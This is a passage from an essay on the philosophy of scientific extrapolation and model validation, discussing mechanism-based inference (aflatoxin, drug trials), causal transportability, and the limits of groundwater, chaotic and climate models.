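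That is good evidence that finding the physically correct value can help a model extrapolate. But the data alone don't determine the split. To make it unique, the analyst has to specify the average of $\alpha(x)$ over chosen regions, and without better information the default is zero. That default is wrong for some models. For example, the ball-drop model without air resistance always predicts too short a fall time, so its error at the true value of $g$ can't average zero. An analyst could specify a better average, but would have no reason to without knowing about air resistance.

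## The view that shared mechanisms justify predictions about an untested case

Engineers can predict how tested parts will behave together because they have equations, such as Newton's laws, that hold for the whole. Toxicologists, doctors and economists seldom have anything comparable for a human body or a village. They usually have to use an experiment on one system to answer a question about another. Many of them think the result will hold in the second system if the same mechanism produces the effect in both.

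The philosopher Daniel Steel worked out this view in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). He asks how a causal relationship found in one population can support a reliable conclusion about another population that nobody can study in the same way. Social scientists call this the problem of external validity, or whether an effect found in a study also occurs in other people, places and circumstances.

The simplest policy is to assume that the untested case shares the mechanism unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott points out that this policy makes predictions easiest to justify when people know least, because they are then aware of few differences. But differences can change the outcome. In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) describe a nutrition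 programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Families there often used the extra food to replace ordinary meals. The project also targeted mothers, but men did the shopping, and in many households a mother-in-law made the decisions about food.

### The extrapolator's circle

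Suppose researchers know that a chemical causes a disease in rats by damaging a certain type of cell, and they want to know whether it causes the disease in people. They could check whether the chemical damages the same cells in people and whether that damage leads to the disease. But establishing both steps in people would answer the question without the rats, and if researchers couldn't establish them, they would have no grounds for treating rats as a good guide. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Critics of animal experiments had already used the argument to claim that such experiments are either unreliable or unnecessary.

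Steel's way out is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the system they can study, stage by stage. They then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. Late stages are the most informative, because an early difference matters only if it changes what happens later. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, illustrates this with a chain from an exposure $C$ to a disease $Y$:

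$$C \to X \to A \to Z \to B \to E \to Y$$

Suppose the two systems are most likely to differ at $Z$ and $E$, and that $C$ can affect $Y$ only through $E$. Steel calls a stage like $E$ a bottleneck. If changing $C$ changes $E$ in the target, then no difference at $X$, $A$, $Z$ or $B$ has blocked the influence of $C$ on $E$, and researchers don't need to examine those stages one by one. They still need a reason to think that $E$ leads to $Y$ in the target.

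### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and people

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a mould poison that scientists discovered after contaminated groundnut meal made turkeys ill in 1960. It gives rats liver cancer. But *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025) reports that a standard strain of laboratory mice developed no tumours even when their food contained 150,000 parts per billion. In rainbow trout, 8 parts per billion gave 70% of the fish tumours within a year.

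People who eat food contaminated with aflatoxin get liver cancer more often than others, but many of them also carry the hepatitis B virus, which causes the same cancer. Researchers could not ethically test aflatoxin's effect by feeding it to volunteers, so they wanted to know whether people respond to it like rats or like mice.

Aflatoxin does no harm until enzymes in the liver turn it into a highly reactive compound called an epoxide. The epoxide binds to DNA and damages it, which can cause mutations in genes that control cell growth. In a competing reaction, another enzyme can make the epoxide harmless by attaching it to a small molecule called glutathione.

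Researchers who compared only the first stage would have wrongly predicted that mice are the most vulnerable of the three species, because mouse liver makes the epoxide nearly twice as fast as rat liver and about five times as fast as human liver. A later stage, detoxification, protects the mice. In one comparison, the detoxifying enzyme was about 50 times as active in mouse liver as in rat liver, and aflatoxin bound to mouse DNA only 1.2% as much as to rat DNA. When researchers depleted the mice's glutathione, the binding rose 30-fold, to roughly a third of the level in rats. *NRF2 and the Ambiguous Consequences of Its Activation* (2020) reports that mice lacking the gene for this enzyme also become sensitive to aflatoxin's toxic effects on the liver. This is strong evidence that detoxification is the stage that matters, because the mice's resistance fell when researchers changed it.

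Human liver has little or no ability to detoxify the epoxide in this way. Human cells in the laboratory also develop the same kind of mutation as the cells of exposed rats. Steel concludes that the rat is a better model for people than the mouse.

Later work supports that conclusion but makes the match between rats and people look less close. Gerdemann and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes*, confirmed that human liver cells detoxify the epoxide poorly. But the rat cells seemed to attach it to glutathione about as well as the mouse cells did, and still suffered a lot of DNA damage. They call the three species' overall patterns of breakdown products "hardly comparable". Liver cells can change in a dish, so these results may not hold in a living liver. Rats and people also use different enzymes to make the epoxide. Eaton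 and colleagues conclude that at the low doses in food, people rely mainly on CYP1A2, whose rat counterpart contributes little.

So rats and people share the steps of the mechanism but not all of its parts. This supports the claim that aflatoxin can cause cancer in people, but not an estimate of how many cancers a given dose will cause. Steel noted that people had more aflatoxin bound to their DNA than rats did, and Trott takes this to suggest that the effect in people is at least as large as in rats. The newer experiments make that doubtful. In four hours, human cells processed about 20% of a low dose, compared with 78% for rat cells, and the rat cells had the most DNA damage of the three species. The review *Aflatoxin B1* (2026) recommends checking important findings from animals against human data before acting on them.

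### Reweighting a result for a new population

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim treat the same problem mathematically in *External Validity* (2014). They call a causal effect transportable if one can calculate it for a target population by combining experiments done elsewhere with observations of the target. They complain that most writers only list what could go wrong with such inferences, and that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

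Their main example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older. If $z$ stands for age group and an asterisk marks New York, the formula is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

This means multiplying the trial result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population, then adding the products.

Suppose a treatment improves some score by 10 points in young people and 2 points in old people. A trial with equal numbers of each shows an average improvement of 6. If 80% of the target population is old, the prediction is

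$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 2 = 3.6$$

The calculation is valid only if the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both places. If old people in the target gained 5 points instead of 2, the true average would be 6, and adjusting for age would have made the prediction worse.

Pearl and Bareinboim make this assumption explicit in a diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an extra marker points to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. The formula allows a marker on age but not on the outcome. Leaving out a marker asserts that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations, which is the kind of particular fact that Norton thinks every induction needs. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) gives a method for determining from the diagram whether the result is transportable.

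The data alone may not show where the markers belong. Suppose the trial recorded language skills instead of age. In Los Angeles, all the old people are fluent and none of the young people are, so the trial shows an effect of 2 for fluent people and 10 for the rest. In New York, half the people are old, as in the trial, but some of the young are fluent too, so 80% of the population is fluent. Reweighting by fluency gives 3.6 again, but the right answer is 6, because fluency doesn't influence the treatment's effect and the ages are the same. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the recorded data can't distinguish this case from one where the two cities differ in age, so placing the markers requires knowing why more people are fluent in New York.

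The mathematics also contains a version of the extrapolator's circle. Sometimes observations of the target are enough to calculate the effect there without the trial, which Pearl and Bareinboim call a "trivially transportable" effect. At the other extreme, if every variable has a marker, the two populations may share no mechanism, and the trial is useless.

### How much must one know about the target?

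Khosrowi objects that reweighting corrects only for differences in the makeup of two populations, such as their shares of old people or of others who respond unusually. But a characteristic may also have a different influence in each population, or the cause may have no path to the effect in one of them. In Bangladesh, for example, reweighting the Tamil Nadu results by the mothers' ages would not have helped, because food often didn't reach the children as planned.

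Khosrowi makes the point with a simple equation, in which the effect of one more unit of $X$ on $Y$ depends on a third variable $W$:

$$\text{effect} = b + gW$$

Suppose $X$ is schooling, $Y$ is test scores and $W$ is weekly hours of extra lessons. A study finds that $b$ is 1 and $g$ is 0.5. For a target where pupils have two hours of extra lessons, the predicted effect is 2 points. But if other pupils there tease anyone who needs extra lessons, the lessons may damage confidence. If $g$ is −0.5 in the target, the effect is zero. Researchers couldn't detect this difference by counting hours of lessons. They could detect it by running an experiment in the target, but that would also measure the effect of schooling directly, so they wouldn't need the original study.

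Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram does. They reply that any attempt to justify applying a result from one population to another requires this knowledge, and that the diagram at least shows what researchers need to find out. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but researchers still have to obtain that knowledge.

Khosrowi also doubts that comparative process tracing can help much with new policies if researchers rely only on statistics from the target. People had been eating aflatoxin for years, so there were human data on exposure and cancer. By contrast, suppose free insecticide-treated bed nets have reduced malaria in one country, and a government wants to try them in another. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Nobody in the second country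 has ever had the nets, so there are no records of how people there use them.

In such cases Khosrowi suggests using other kinds of evidence. Researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents and local experts what people would do with a free net. The answers may be mistaken or dishonest, and they won't show how much malaria the nets would prevent, but they could reveal a problem serious enough to ruin the programme. This is still comparative process tracing, with the mosquitoes in the role that human liver cells had in the aflatoxin research.

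An intervention can also change the mechanism itself. Steel's example comes from the anthropologist James Scott, who described an irrigation project that allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first rich and poor villagers both benefited. But landowners now had to harvest quickly to plant the second crop, so they began renting combine harvesters instead of hiring labourers. The labourers lost wages, along with the feasts and bonuses that landowners had used to keep them available. Even a perfect account of how the village worked before the project would have been inaccurate afterwards.

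### Medical predictions that failed

Howick and colleagues worry more generally that people rarely know enough about mechanisms to rely on them. Doctors once expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to save lives after heart attacks. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1,827 patients received either one of these drugs or a placebo. After ten months, 4.5% of those taking encainide or flecainide had died of arrhythmias or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those taking the placebo. The drugs had set off another mechanism that nobody suspected. Checking that the drugs reduced extra heartbeats in a new group of patients would not have revealed the danger, so extra heartbeats were not a true bottleneck.

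*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* replies that this kind of failure comes from predicting an effect from a mechanism alone. In extrapolation, researchers have already observed the effect in one population and use the mechanism only to judge whether it will occur in another. This answers the case of the heart drugs well, because doctors had relied on a theory about extra heartbeats without a trial that counted deaths.

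But the same paper describes a failure that this reply doesn't cover. TGN1412 was an antibody designed to activate immune cells through a receptor called CD28. The part of the receptor outside the cell is identical in humans and in the monkeys that researchers used to test the drug. In the first human trial, six volunteers suffered a catastrophic immune reaction to one five-hundredth of a dose that had caused no observed harm in the monkeys. Later research suggested that the human cells responsible have the CD28 receptor while the equivalent monkey cells lack it, a difference that comparing the receptors themselves would not reveal.

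The paper recommends testing a drug on several species that differ from one another, then investigating any exceptions. Compactin, the first statin, had almost no effect on cholesterol in rats. Akira Endo and his colleagues found that rat livers compensate by making more of the enzyme the drug blocks, which suggested that the drug would work in species whose livers don't. It lowered cholesterol in dogs and monkeys. Understanding the mechanism saved statins, which doctors now prescribe widely, from being abandoned because of a misleading result in rats.

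Even findings about mechanisms may not hold outside the laboratory. St John's wort, a herbal remedy, increases the activity of liver enzymes that break down many steroids, but a clinical study found that it didn't reduce patients' levels of androgenic steroids. The aflatoxin research had a similar problem. One team used concentrations of 25 micromoles per litre or more and concluded that the enzyme CYP3A4 was the most important in making the epoxide. Another team included much lower concentrations, closer to those people encounter, and found that CYP1A2 was far more important at those levels.

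Howick and colleagues add that mechanisms can behave paradoxically. Epilepsy drugs sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes make depression worse. They object to the reply that some undiscovered mechanism explains each exception, because it assumes the body is deterministic. Even if such a mechanism exists, it doesn't help a doctor predict which patients will react badly while it remains unknown.

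Howick and colleagues' least convincing objection is that Steel never escapes the circle, because researchers had to study human metabolism to show that people resemble rats, which made the rats redundant. Yet they note that the human study Steel cites used laboratory samples and did not measure clinical outcomes. The samples could show how people process aflatoxin but not that this leads to cancer, and the rats provided evidence for that step.

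They do accept that mechanisms are sometimes useful, especially as a warning. Benoxaprofen did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks down this drug, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors had good reason to expect harm. Mechanisms are easier to use for casting doubt on a prediction than for supporting one, because a single important difference is enough to raise doubt, whereas researchers have to rule out every difference that would matter to show that a prediction is safe.

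### Starting from the target

Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, argues that researchers shouldn't begin with a result from somewhere else and ask how far it extends. They should begin with a hypothesis about the target and ask what evidence would support it. Reiss points out that extrapolation adds a second source of error to the first. Suppose the best direct study of the target would be right with probability 0.7, and the step from a model system to the target is right with probability 0.85. The study of the model system must then have a reliability of at least

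$$0.7 / 0.85 \approx 0.82$$

before the indirect route is any better.

Results from animals can still be useful on this approach. In experiments, vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, gave mice and rats a liver cancer called angiosarcoma. Researchers later found the same cancer in people exposed to the chemical. Angiosarcoma is so rare that other causes could hardly explain the association. The human data justified the conclusion that vinyl chloride causes the cancer in people, and researchers knew from the animal experiments which cancer to look for.

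This is good advice when there are human data to examine. But Reiss's calculation treats direct study and extrapolation as alternatives, and researchers can often combine them. Starting from the target also doesn't always avoid the question of shared mechanisms. The International Agency for Research on Cancer can classify a substance as "probably carcinogenic to humans" despite inadequate human evidence if there is sufficient evidence from animals and strong evidence that the mechanism also operates in people. Reiss finds that animal evidence very rarely raises a substance to this category, and thinks it will do so more often only when scientists know more about how animal results generally relate to human ones. Until then, someone who has to decide about a new chemical must judge the mechanism from the available evidence.

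### When partial knowledge is enough

Khosrowi's later paper *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (2021) treats the circle as a matter of degree, which depends on how much the original study still contributes once researchers have gathered their facts about the target. One way to judge this is to ask whether the conclusion, or confidence in it, would change if the study had come out differently. If rats with heavily damaged DNA had never developed cancer, the results from human liver cells would have been much less alarming, so the rat study contributed a great deal. Similarly, nobody could predict a treatment's effect just from knowing that 80% of a population is old, so the prediction of 3.6 depends on the trial.

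Partial knowledge therefore breaks the circle when researchers can obtain it without first measuring the effect in the target, and when it covers the places where the target might differ in a relevant way. The developers of TGN1412 met the first condition but not the second. A wind-tunnel test of the softball meets the first condition, and it also meets the second if only the airflow might differ in a relevant way between the shorter and longer falls.

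How much researchers need to know also depends on the claim. To conclude that aflatoxin can cause cancer in people, they need evidence that no stage blocks the process and that nothing else cancels its effect. To predict the number of cancers, they also need to know how fast the stages run in people and how often damaged DNA leads to a tumour.

Reiss notes that Hume's problem has the same form, with the past as the studied system and the future as the target. Comparative process tracing can't solve that version, because nobody can sample the future and compare it with the past.

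## The view that models of open systems show only what may happen

Comparing mechanisms works best when researchers know where two systems are likely to differ. Hydrologists who model the water beneath a proposed nuclear waste site are in a worse position, because they have seen very little of the rock and the climate above it may change over thousands of years. Oreskes and colleagues used such models among their main examples when they argued in 1994 that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. By "verify" they meant showing that a model is true, not checking that a program solves its equations. They were objecting to official language, such as the US Department of Energy's, which defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world".

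### Open systems and rival models

A closed system, in their sense, is one whose components are all known and independently established. They think only formal systems such as mathematics qualify. To illustrate an open system, they imagine a writer who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the writer is out because of a death in the family. The statement was honest but incomplete, and nobody could have listed in advance everything that might interfere with the plan.

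A groundwater model is open in several ways. It needs a value for hydraulic conductivity, which is how easily water passes through the rock, in every block of the model, and a block may be tens of metres or even kilometres across. Hydrologists usually measure conductivity on much smaller samples, and drilling enough holes to measure it everywhere would change the rock. Modellers therefore make assumptions about what they can't measure, for instance that the minerals and the water have reached chemical equilibrium, although many rocks contain evidence that they haven't.

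Because modelers have to assume so much, different models can fit the same data. In a simple model of steady flow, the height of the water table depends on the ratio of the rain that soaks in to the conductivity of the rock. Suppose one model has 50 mm of rain soaking in each year, and another has 100 mm and rock that is twice as conductive. They give identical water levels, but water moves twice as fast in the second. A contaminant that takes 1,000 years to reach a well in the first model takes 500 in the second, and no number of water-level measurements would show which is right.

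Errors can also cancel, so that a faulty model appears correct. Hydrologists often calibrate a model on part of their data and test it on the rest, but Oreskes and colleagues report that the test usually goes badly and the parameters are then adjusted again. They call the resulting fit "forced empirical adequacy". Beven and Lane (2019), in *Invalidation of Models and Fitness-for-Purpose*, give an example from flood modelling, where a single roughness number stands for several ways a river loses energy. When researchers offered a better way to determine this number, practitioners largely rejected the method because they needed to adjust the number to make their models match observations.

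Oreskes and colleagues conclude that agreement with observation can confirm a model to some degree but never establish that it is true, and that the main value of models is heuristic. Researchers can use models to identify the most useful measurements, explore "what if" questions and expose weaknesses in accepted ideas.

### What logic alone implies

Part of this argument applies to every science. A successful prediction doesn't prove the theory behind it, because something else could have produced the same result. If a writer stays home whenever it rains, finding the writer at home doesn't prove that it is raining. Oreskes and colleagues accept that this problem rules out verifying "a scientific hypothesis of any kind". It therefore gives no reason to trust a groundwater model less than an eclipse forecast. It also can't show that a model's value is mainly heuristic, since people rely on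 eclipse forecasts without proof of the theory of gravitation. Oreskes and colleagues also accept that confirming observations make a hypothesis more probable, which is often all a user needs.

The case against models of natural systems has to rest on how open those systems are, which is a matter of degree. The solar system is open too, since passing objects pull on the planets, but their pull is too weak to affect the eclipses of the next century. Under a waste site, the influences a model omits may be as large as those it includes. Oreskes and colleagues consider changes in the geology "almost certain" given enough time. People can investigate, at least in part, how much these omissions affect a given prediction.

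The best evidence for their pessimism comes from later checks on groundwater models that had matched past data. In a review of five such checks, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Usually the modellers had misunderstood the system or hadn't anticipated a change in it, and in several cases they had calibrated on records too short to cover the range of natural conditions. Five studies in one field are a small sample, though. Anyone who infers from them that the next model will fail is also relying on a record of past predictions, as defenders of successful models do.

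### A fish pond with a slightly wrong equation

Even if data can make a model more probable, its users may not be able to rely on probabilistic forecasts in place of definite ones. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that a tiny error in a model's equations can ruin both kinds of forecast.

They imagine a pond in which $r_t$ is the density of fish in week $t$, as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A student models it with the logistic map, a standard equation for a population that grows when it is small and crashes when it is crowded:

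$$r_{t+1} = 4r_t(1-r_t)$$

The fish actually follow a slightly different equation:

$$r_{t+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,4r_t(1-r_t) + \tfrac{16}{5}\,\varepsilon\, r_t(1-2r_t^2+r_t^3)$$

Frigg and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. The comparison is easier if $u$ stands for $r_t(1-r_t)$. The student's equation is then $4u$, and the true one simplifies to $3.92u + 0.32u^2$. The difference between them is

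$$0.32\,u\,(0.25-u)$$

This is largest when $u$ is 0.125, where it equals 0.005. So a student who knows this week's density exactly will never be wrong about next week's by more than half a percent of the pond's capacity. Starting both equations at a density of 0.4 gives these results:

| Week | Student's equation | True equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.960 | 0.959 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
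| 6 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| 8 | 0.358 | 0.216 |
| 10 | 0.298 | 0.877 |

The two agree to within 0.005 for four weeks. By week 10, the student expects the pond to be less than a third full, but it is nearly nine tenths full.

Forecasters already know that small errors in the starting conditions can grow like this (the "butterfly effect"), so they run a model from many slightly different starting points and treat the spread of results as probabilities. This works if the equation is right, because the spread then reflects what might really happen, but a wrong equation can put the whole spread in the wrong place. Frigg and colleagues ran both equations from 1,024 starting points close together. The results overlapped well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. They then repeated this with 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions. After eight weeks, the student's probabilities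 were roughly right in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as wrong as in the first run.

Even the four-week forecasts were not safe to bet on. The student opens a casino where people bet on which of 32 ranges the density will fall in after four weeks, and sets the odds from the model's probabilities. If the model gives an outcome a probability of 1% when the true probability is 10%, the casino pays £100 for a winning £1 stake and loses an average of £9 per bet. Nine gamblers use simple fixed rules and know nothing that the student doesn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had increased their money at least tenfold. In repeated runs where the casino started with £1,000,000, most casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted beyond about 40.

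Frigg and colleagues tentatively suggest that the student should stop treating the model's figures as probabilities and offer shorter odds. When the casino treated no outcome as less than 20% likely, none of the gamblers made money. But that meant never paying more than five times the stake on any of 32 ranges, whereas a fair wheel with 32 equal slots would pay 32 times. If users can rely on a model only at such short odds, they learn little from it about which range to expect.

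### How far the pond generalises

Frigg and colleagues conclude that a nonlinear model's probability forecasts are compromised if the model has "only the slightest" structural error. They want modellers who make quantitative predictions to show that their models are immune to this problem. One of their targets is UKCP09, a British project that offered detailed probabilities for quantities such as the temperature on London's hottest day in 2080. They add that their argument does not cast doubt on the reality of human-caused climate change.

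In *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2016), William Goodwin and Eric Winsberg treat this as an argument by analogy, which is only as strong as the resemblance between the pond and the model in question. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, examine the mathematics. (Erica Thompson had named the supposed effect after the hawkmoth, as a less conspicuous relative of the butterfly.)

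They point out that nonlinearity plays no real part in the argument. If the fish in the pond multiply half as fast, the student's equation becomes $2u$ and the true one $1.96u + 0.16u^2$. Both are still nonlinear, but from any starting density between empty and full they settle at exactly 0.5, so the student's long-range forecasts are excellent. The original pond is hard to predict because it is chaotic, so small differences of every kind grow.

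Nabergall and colleagues also doubt that the two original equations are close in a useful sense. They prove that one can add a small enough multiple of any function to an equation and keep the error over one step as small as one likes. This allows so many equations that, unsurprisingly, some diverge from the original quickly, while others stay close to it forever. It matters whether the mistakes scientists actually make resemble the one in the pond, and we can't learn that from an invented example.

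Frigg and colleagues had supported their generalisation with theorems about structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour intact. Many systems lack this property. But as Nabergall and colleagues note, this means only that small changes aren't guaranteed to preserve the pattern, and a single nearby equation with a different pattern is enough to remove the guarantee. Astronomers predict the solar system very well even though it isn't structurally stable. Frigg and colleagues themselves called this part of their case a plausibility argument, not a proof.

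The pond example also suggests that the kind of prediction matters. By weeks 16 and 32, the student's distribution and the true one look similar again because both have spread out into the pond's long-run pattern. Someone who wanted to know how often the pond is nearly empty might therefore get a good answer from the wrong equation. Frigg and colleagues reply that nobody can assume this convergence elsewhere, and that a changing climate has no fixed long-run pattern to settle into.

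The critics are right that the general claim is too strong, but their evidence is reassuring only about some errors. They report that small changes to a climate model, such as adjusting its parameters, usually have small effects, but they grant that adding new physics can have large ones. Adding chemical reactions on the surface of polar clouds to an atmospheric model produces the ozone hole, which no adjustment of the starting conditions would have done. Varying existing models can't show how much a missing process would matter. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that people have to examine the evidence case by case. Frigg and Smith (2022) reject the criticisms in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* and maintain that structural error limits what an unstable model can forecast, even in principle.

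### Possibilities instead of probabilities

Some philosophers think that climate scientists should usually not assign probabilities to their models' predictions. Possibilism, which Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav have defended, holds that a model result shows at most that something could happen. A simulation in which an ocean current collapses would be a reason to take collapse seriously, but it wouldn't show how likely collapse is.

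Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2025), bases this view on the mixed record of climate models, each of which succeeds at some things and fails at others. To turn this record into a probability, we have to know what each success or failure implies for the prediction in question, and the main tool for working that out is the model itself. This is a better argument than the simplest one, that climate models contain false assumptions, because all models do.

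Katzav's example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards. Models from about 2010 could simulate its collapse this century only if they received about ten times the amount of fresh water that, by the best estimates, had caused past collapses. This fault clearly affected the models' predictions, but nobody had a well-supported estimate of its effect, so a probability calculated from those models would have been wrong by an unknown amount.

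Katzav also argues that a low probability is a poor way to express ignorance. Volcanologists can give a low probability to a supereruption by 2100 because such eruptions are known to be rare. But scientists don't yet know whether tall Antarctic ice cliffs could collapse in a way that adds substantially to sea level by then. Giving both events a 1% chance would hide this difference in knowledge.

Possibility theory keeps them apart. It gives each claim a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (fully possible), with partial possibilities in between for claims whose status is unclear. The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two numbers, not their sum:

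$$\Pi(A \cup B) = \max\big(\Pi(A), \Pi(B)\big)$$

If one model is enough to show that an outcome is fully possible, the outcome's degree of possibility is already 1, and nine more models that agree don't raise it. This prevents users from gaining confidence from agreement among models that may share the same fault, but also from agreement that is good evidence.

### What "possible" means

Under the usual definition, a claim is possible if nobody recognises that it conflicts with what is known. Katzav objects that claims can then count as possible merely because people are ignorant. For example, a six-year-old who doesn't know that a computer must be on to be hacked may think the child next door could have hacked into one that was switched off. Someone who knows very little would have to take countless such claims seriously, though most of them describe things that could not happen.

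Betz requires that a possible claim be consistent with everything we know. Katzav thinks this is too strict, because a climate study can check a prediction against only part of the relevant knowledge. Under his own definition, a claim is possible if nobody knows it to be false and it fits knowledge that is roughly right about "the basic way things are" in the claim's domain, meaning the domain's circumstances and its laws or mechanisms. For example, very simple models had suggested that carbon dioxide emissions might delay the next ice age. Katzav holds that scientists could treat this as a genuine possibility only once models with a crude but three-dimensional climate produced the delay.

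Katzav also rejects attempts to define possibilities through probabilities. Le Cozannet and colleagues (2017) started from an official estimate that, under high emissions, sea level had at least a 66% chance of rising by 0.52 to 0.98 m by 2100. They called rises within this range fully possible and gave all others a possibility of at most 0.34. Katzav replies that coastal planners should take an outcome with a 34% chance seriously, so it must count as fully possible. The method also keeps the original 66%, the sort of figure that possibilists distrust.

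Katzav's definition is the most useful of these, but it makes possibilism less cautious than it first appears. The two rules for the softball give 5.15 and 5.41 seconds for a fall of 100 m, and a possibilist could reasonably call both times possible. A time of 3 seconds is impossible, because even without air the ball would need about 4.5. Yet 3 seconds is consistent with all the drops from 60 m. Excluding it requires extrapolating from those drops, by assuming that gravity works in the usual way higher up. Any list of what may happen relies on some knowledge of how unobserved cases behave, and Hume's argument applies to that knowledge too.

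### Dethier's case for keeping probabilities

Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, accepts that possibilities may sometimes be the better choice but denies that they can replace probabilities in general. The strongest evidence comes from studies of why the planet has already warmed. Put simply, researchers fit the observed pattern of temperature change $Y$ with an equation of the form

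$$Y = \sum_i \beta_i X_i + \nu$$

Each $X_i$ is the pattern that one factor, such as greenhouse gases, would produce. The number $\beta_i$ measures that factor's contribution, and $\nu$ is the climate's natural variation. The patterns usually come from climate models. If models show only what is possible, these studies show only that greenhouse gases may have caused the warming. A possibilist could exempt studies of the past, but scientists also use the estimated contributions to forecast future warming, so the two uses are hard to separate.

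Dethier also argues that possibilism is of little help with extreme outcomes. If models were random draws from the true distribution, the chance that at least one of $n$ models produced an outcome with a probability of 5% would be $1 - 0.95^n$, so it would take 14 models to raise that chance to about one half. A possibilist who infers what is possible from a small group of models will therefore often miss the extremes. A probability curve at least has tails, which statisticians can widen to correct a known bias.

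Katzav replies that possibilists can add what scientists know from outside the models, and points out that widening the tails doesn't help if every model has the same fault, as with the Atlantic circulation. Both replies are fair, but they support using possibilities for particular predictions, not for everything a climate model produces. Dethier suggests a sensible compromise based on rounding. Scientists round at the end of a calculation because rounding at every step would distort the answer. They could likewise calculate with probabilities throughout, then report something coarser if the evidence doesn't justify precise figures.

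It is also hard to plan from possibilities alone. A planner who knows only that half a metre and two metres of sea-level rise are both fully possible can't tell whether a higher sea wall is worth its cost. Katzav notes that people informally rank some possibilities as more remote than others, but the formal theory doesn't yet include such a ranking.

### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher of science Wendy Parker takes a position between the sceptics and those who call models validated. She agrees that trying to confirm a climate model as a whole is pointless, since everyone knows it is false in places. But scientists can test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, such as predicting a certain quantity to within a certain margin. Adequacy depends on the model, its target, who uses it, how, and in what circumstances.

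This changes which evidence counts. In the groundwater example, let $A$ be the claim that a model can predict a contaminant's travel time to within 20%, and let $E$ be a test result. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(\text{not } A \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid \text{not } A)}$$

Suppose the odds that the model is adequate start out even. Matching the water levels barely changes those odds, because modellers adjust the parameters until the levels match, whether or not the model is adequate. Now suppose that hydrologists time how long dye takes to travel through the water between two boreholes. If an adequate model has a 90% chance of predicting that time correctly and an inadequate one has a 10% chance, a correct prediction raises the odds to nine to one, a much larger change than matching thousands of water levels produces.

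Oreskes and colleagues had already criticised talk of adequacy. Modellers at Yucca Mountain, the proposed waste site in Nevada, had argued that a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, and that tests unrelated to compliance waste resources. Oreskes and colleagues replied that the regulations might be inadequate, and that a model's basic ideas are more likely to be right if it succeeds in very different settings. Parker's view can accommodate both points. A badly chosen purpose is a fault in the decision rather than the test, and evidence from other settings counts if it bears on whether the model is adequate for its purpose.

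### When the purpose is itself an extrapolation

The dye takes months to travel between the boreholes, but the contaminant will take centuries to reach the well. If the main danger is that the climate becomes wetter, a model that is inadequate over centuries might still have an 80% chance of predicting the dye correctly. A correct prediction would then raise the odds that the model is adequate only from even to 0.9/0.8, a probability of about 53%. The dye experiment can't show whether to use 10% or 80%, so someone has to judge how the system could change and whether the test would reveal it.

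Parker's view alone therefore doesn't answer the sceptic when the purpose is to predict something unlike anything observed. Beven and Lane raise the same difficulty when they ask whether models that perform well only because of calibration will be equally fit for changed conditions. In a passage that Curry (2019) quotes, *Escape from Model Land* says that until the outcome is known, "the ultimate arbiter must be expert judgment". That is true in that someone must decide, but experts can have better or worse reasons. Knowing that a wetter climate would raise the water table by a calculable amount is a better reason than long experience of fitting water levels.

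People can sometimes justify using a model for a loose purpose when they can't justify using it for a strict one. If the truth lies near one of the two rules for the softball, either rule will do for someone who needs the time of a 100 m fall to within half a second, but someone who needs it to within a tenth of a second has to know which rule is right. One of the two groundwater models predicts that a contaminant arrives in 500 years and the other predicts 1,000, but both imply that it takes more than a century. A regulator who needs only that conclusion has to rule out far fewer surprises.

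Modelers can also avoid failing a test by loosening the model's purpose. Oreskes and colleagues quote a hydrologist who proposed replacing a performance criterion that a model can't meet with something "more plausible yet still acceptable". They ask who decides what is acceptable. If people downstream will drink the water for 600 years, a model that can guarantee only the first hundred is inadequate, even if it meets the easier standard.

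## Can observation without intervention show what a change would do?

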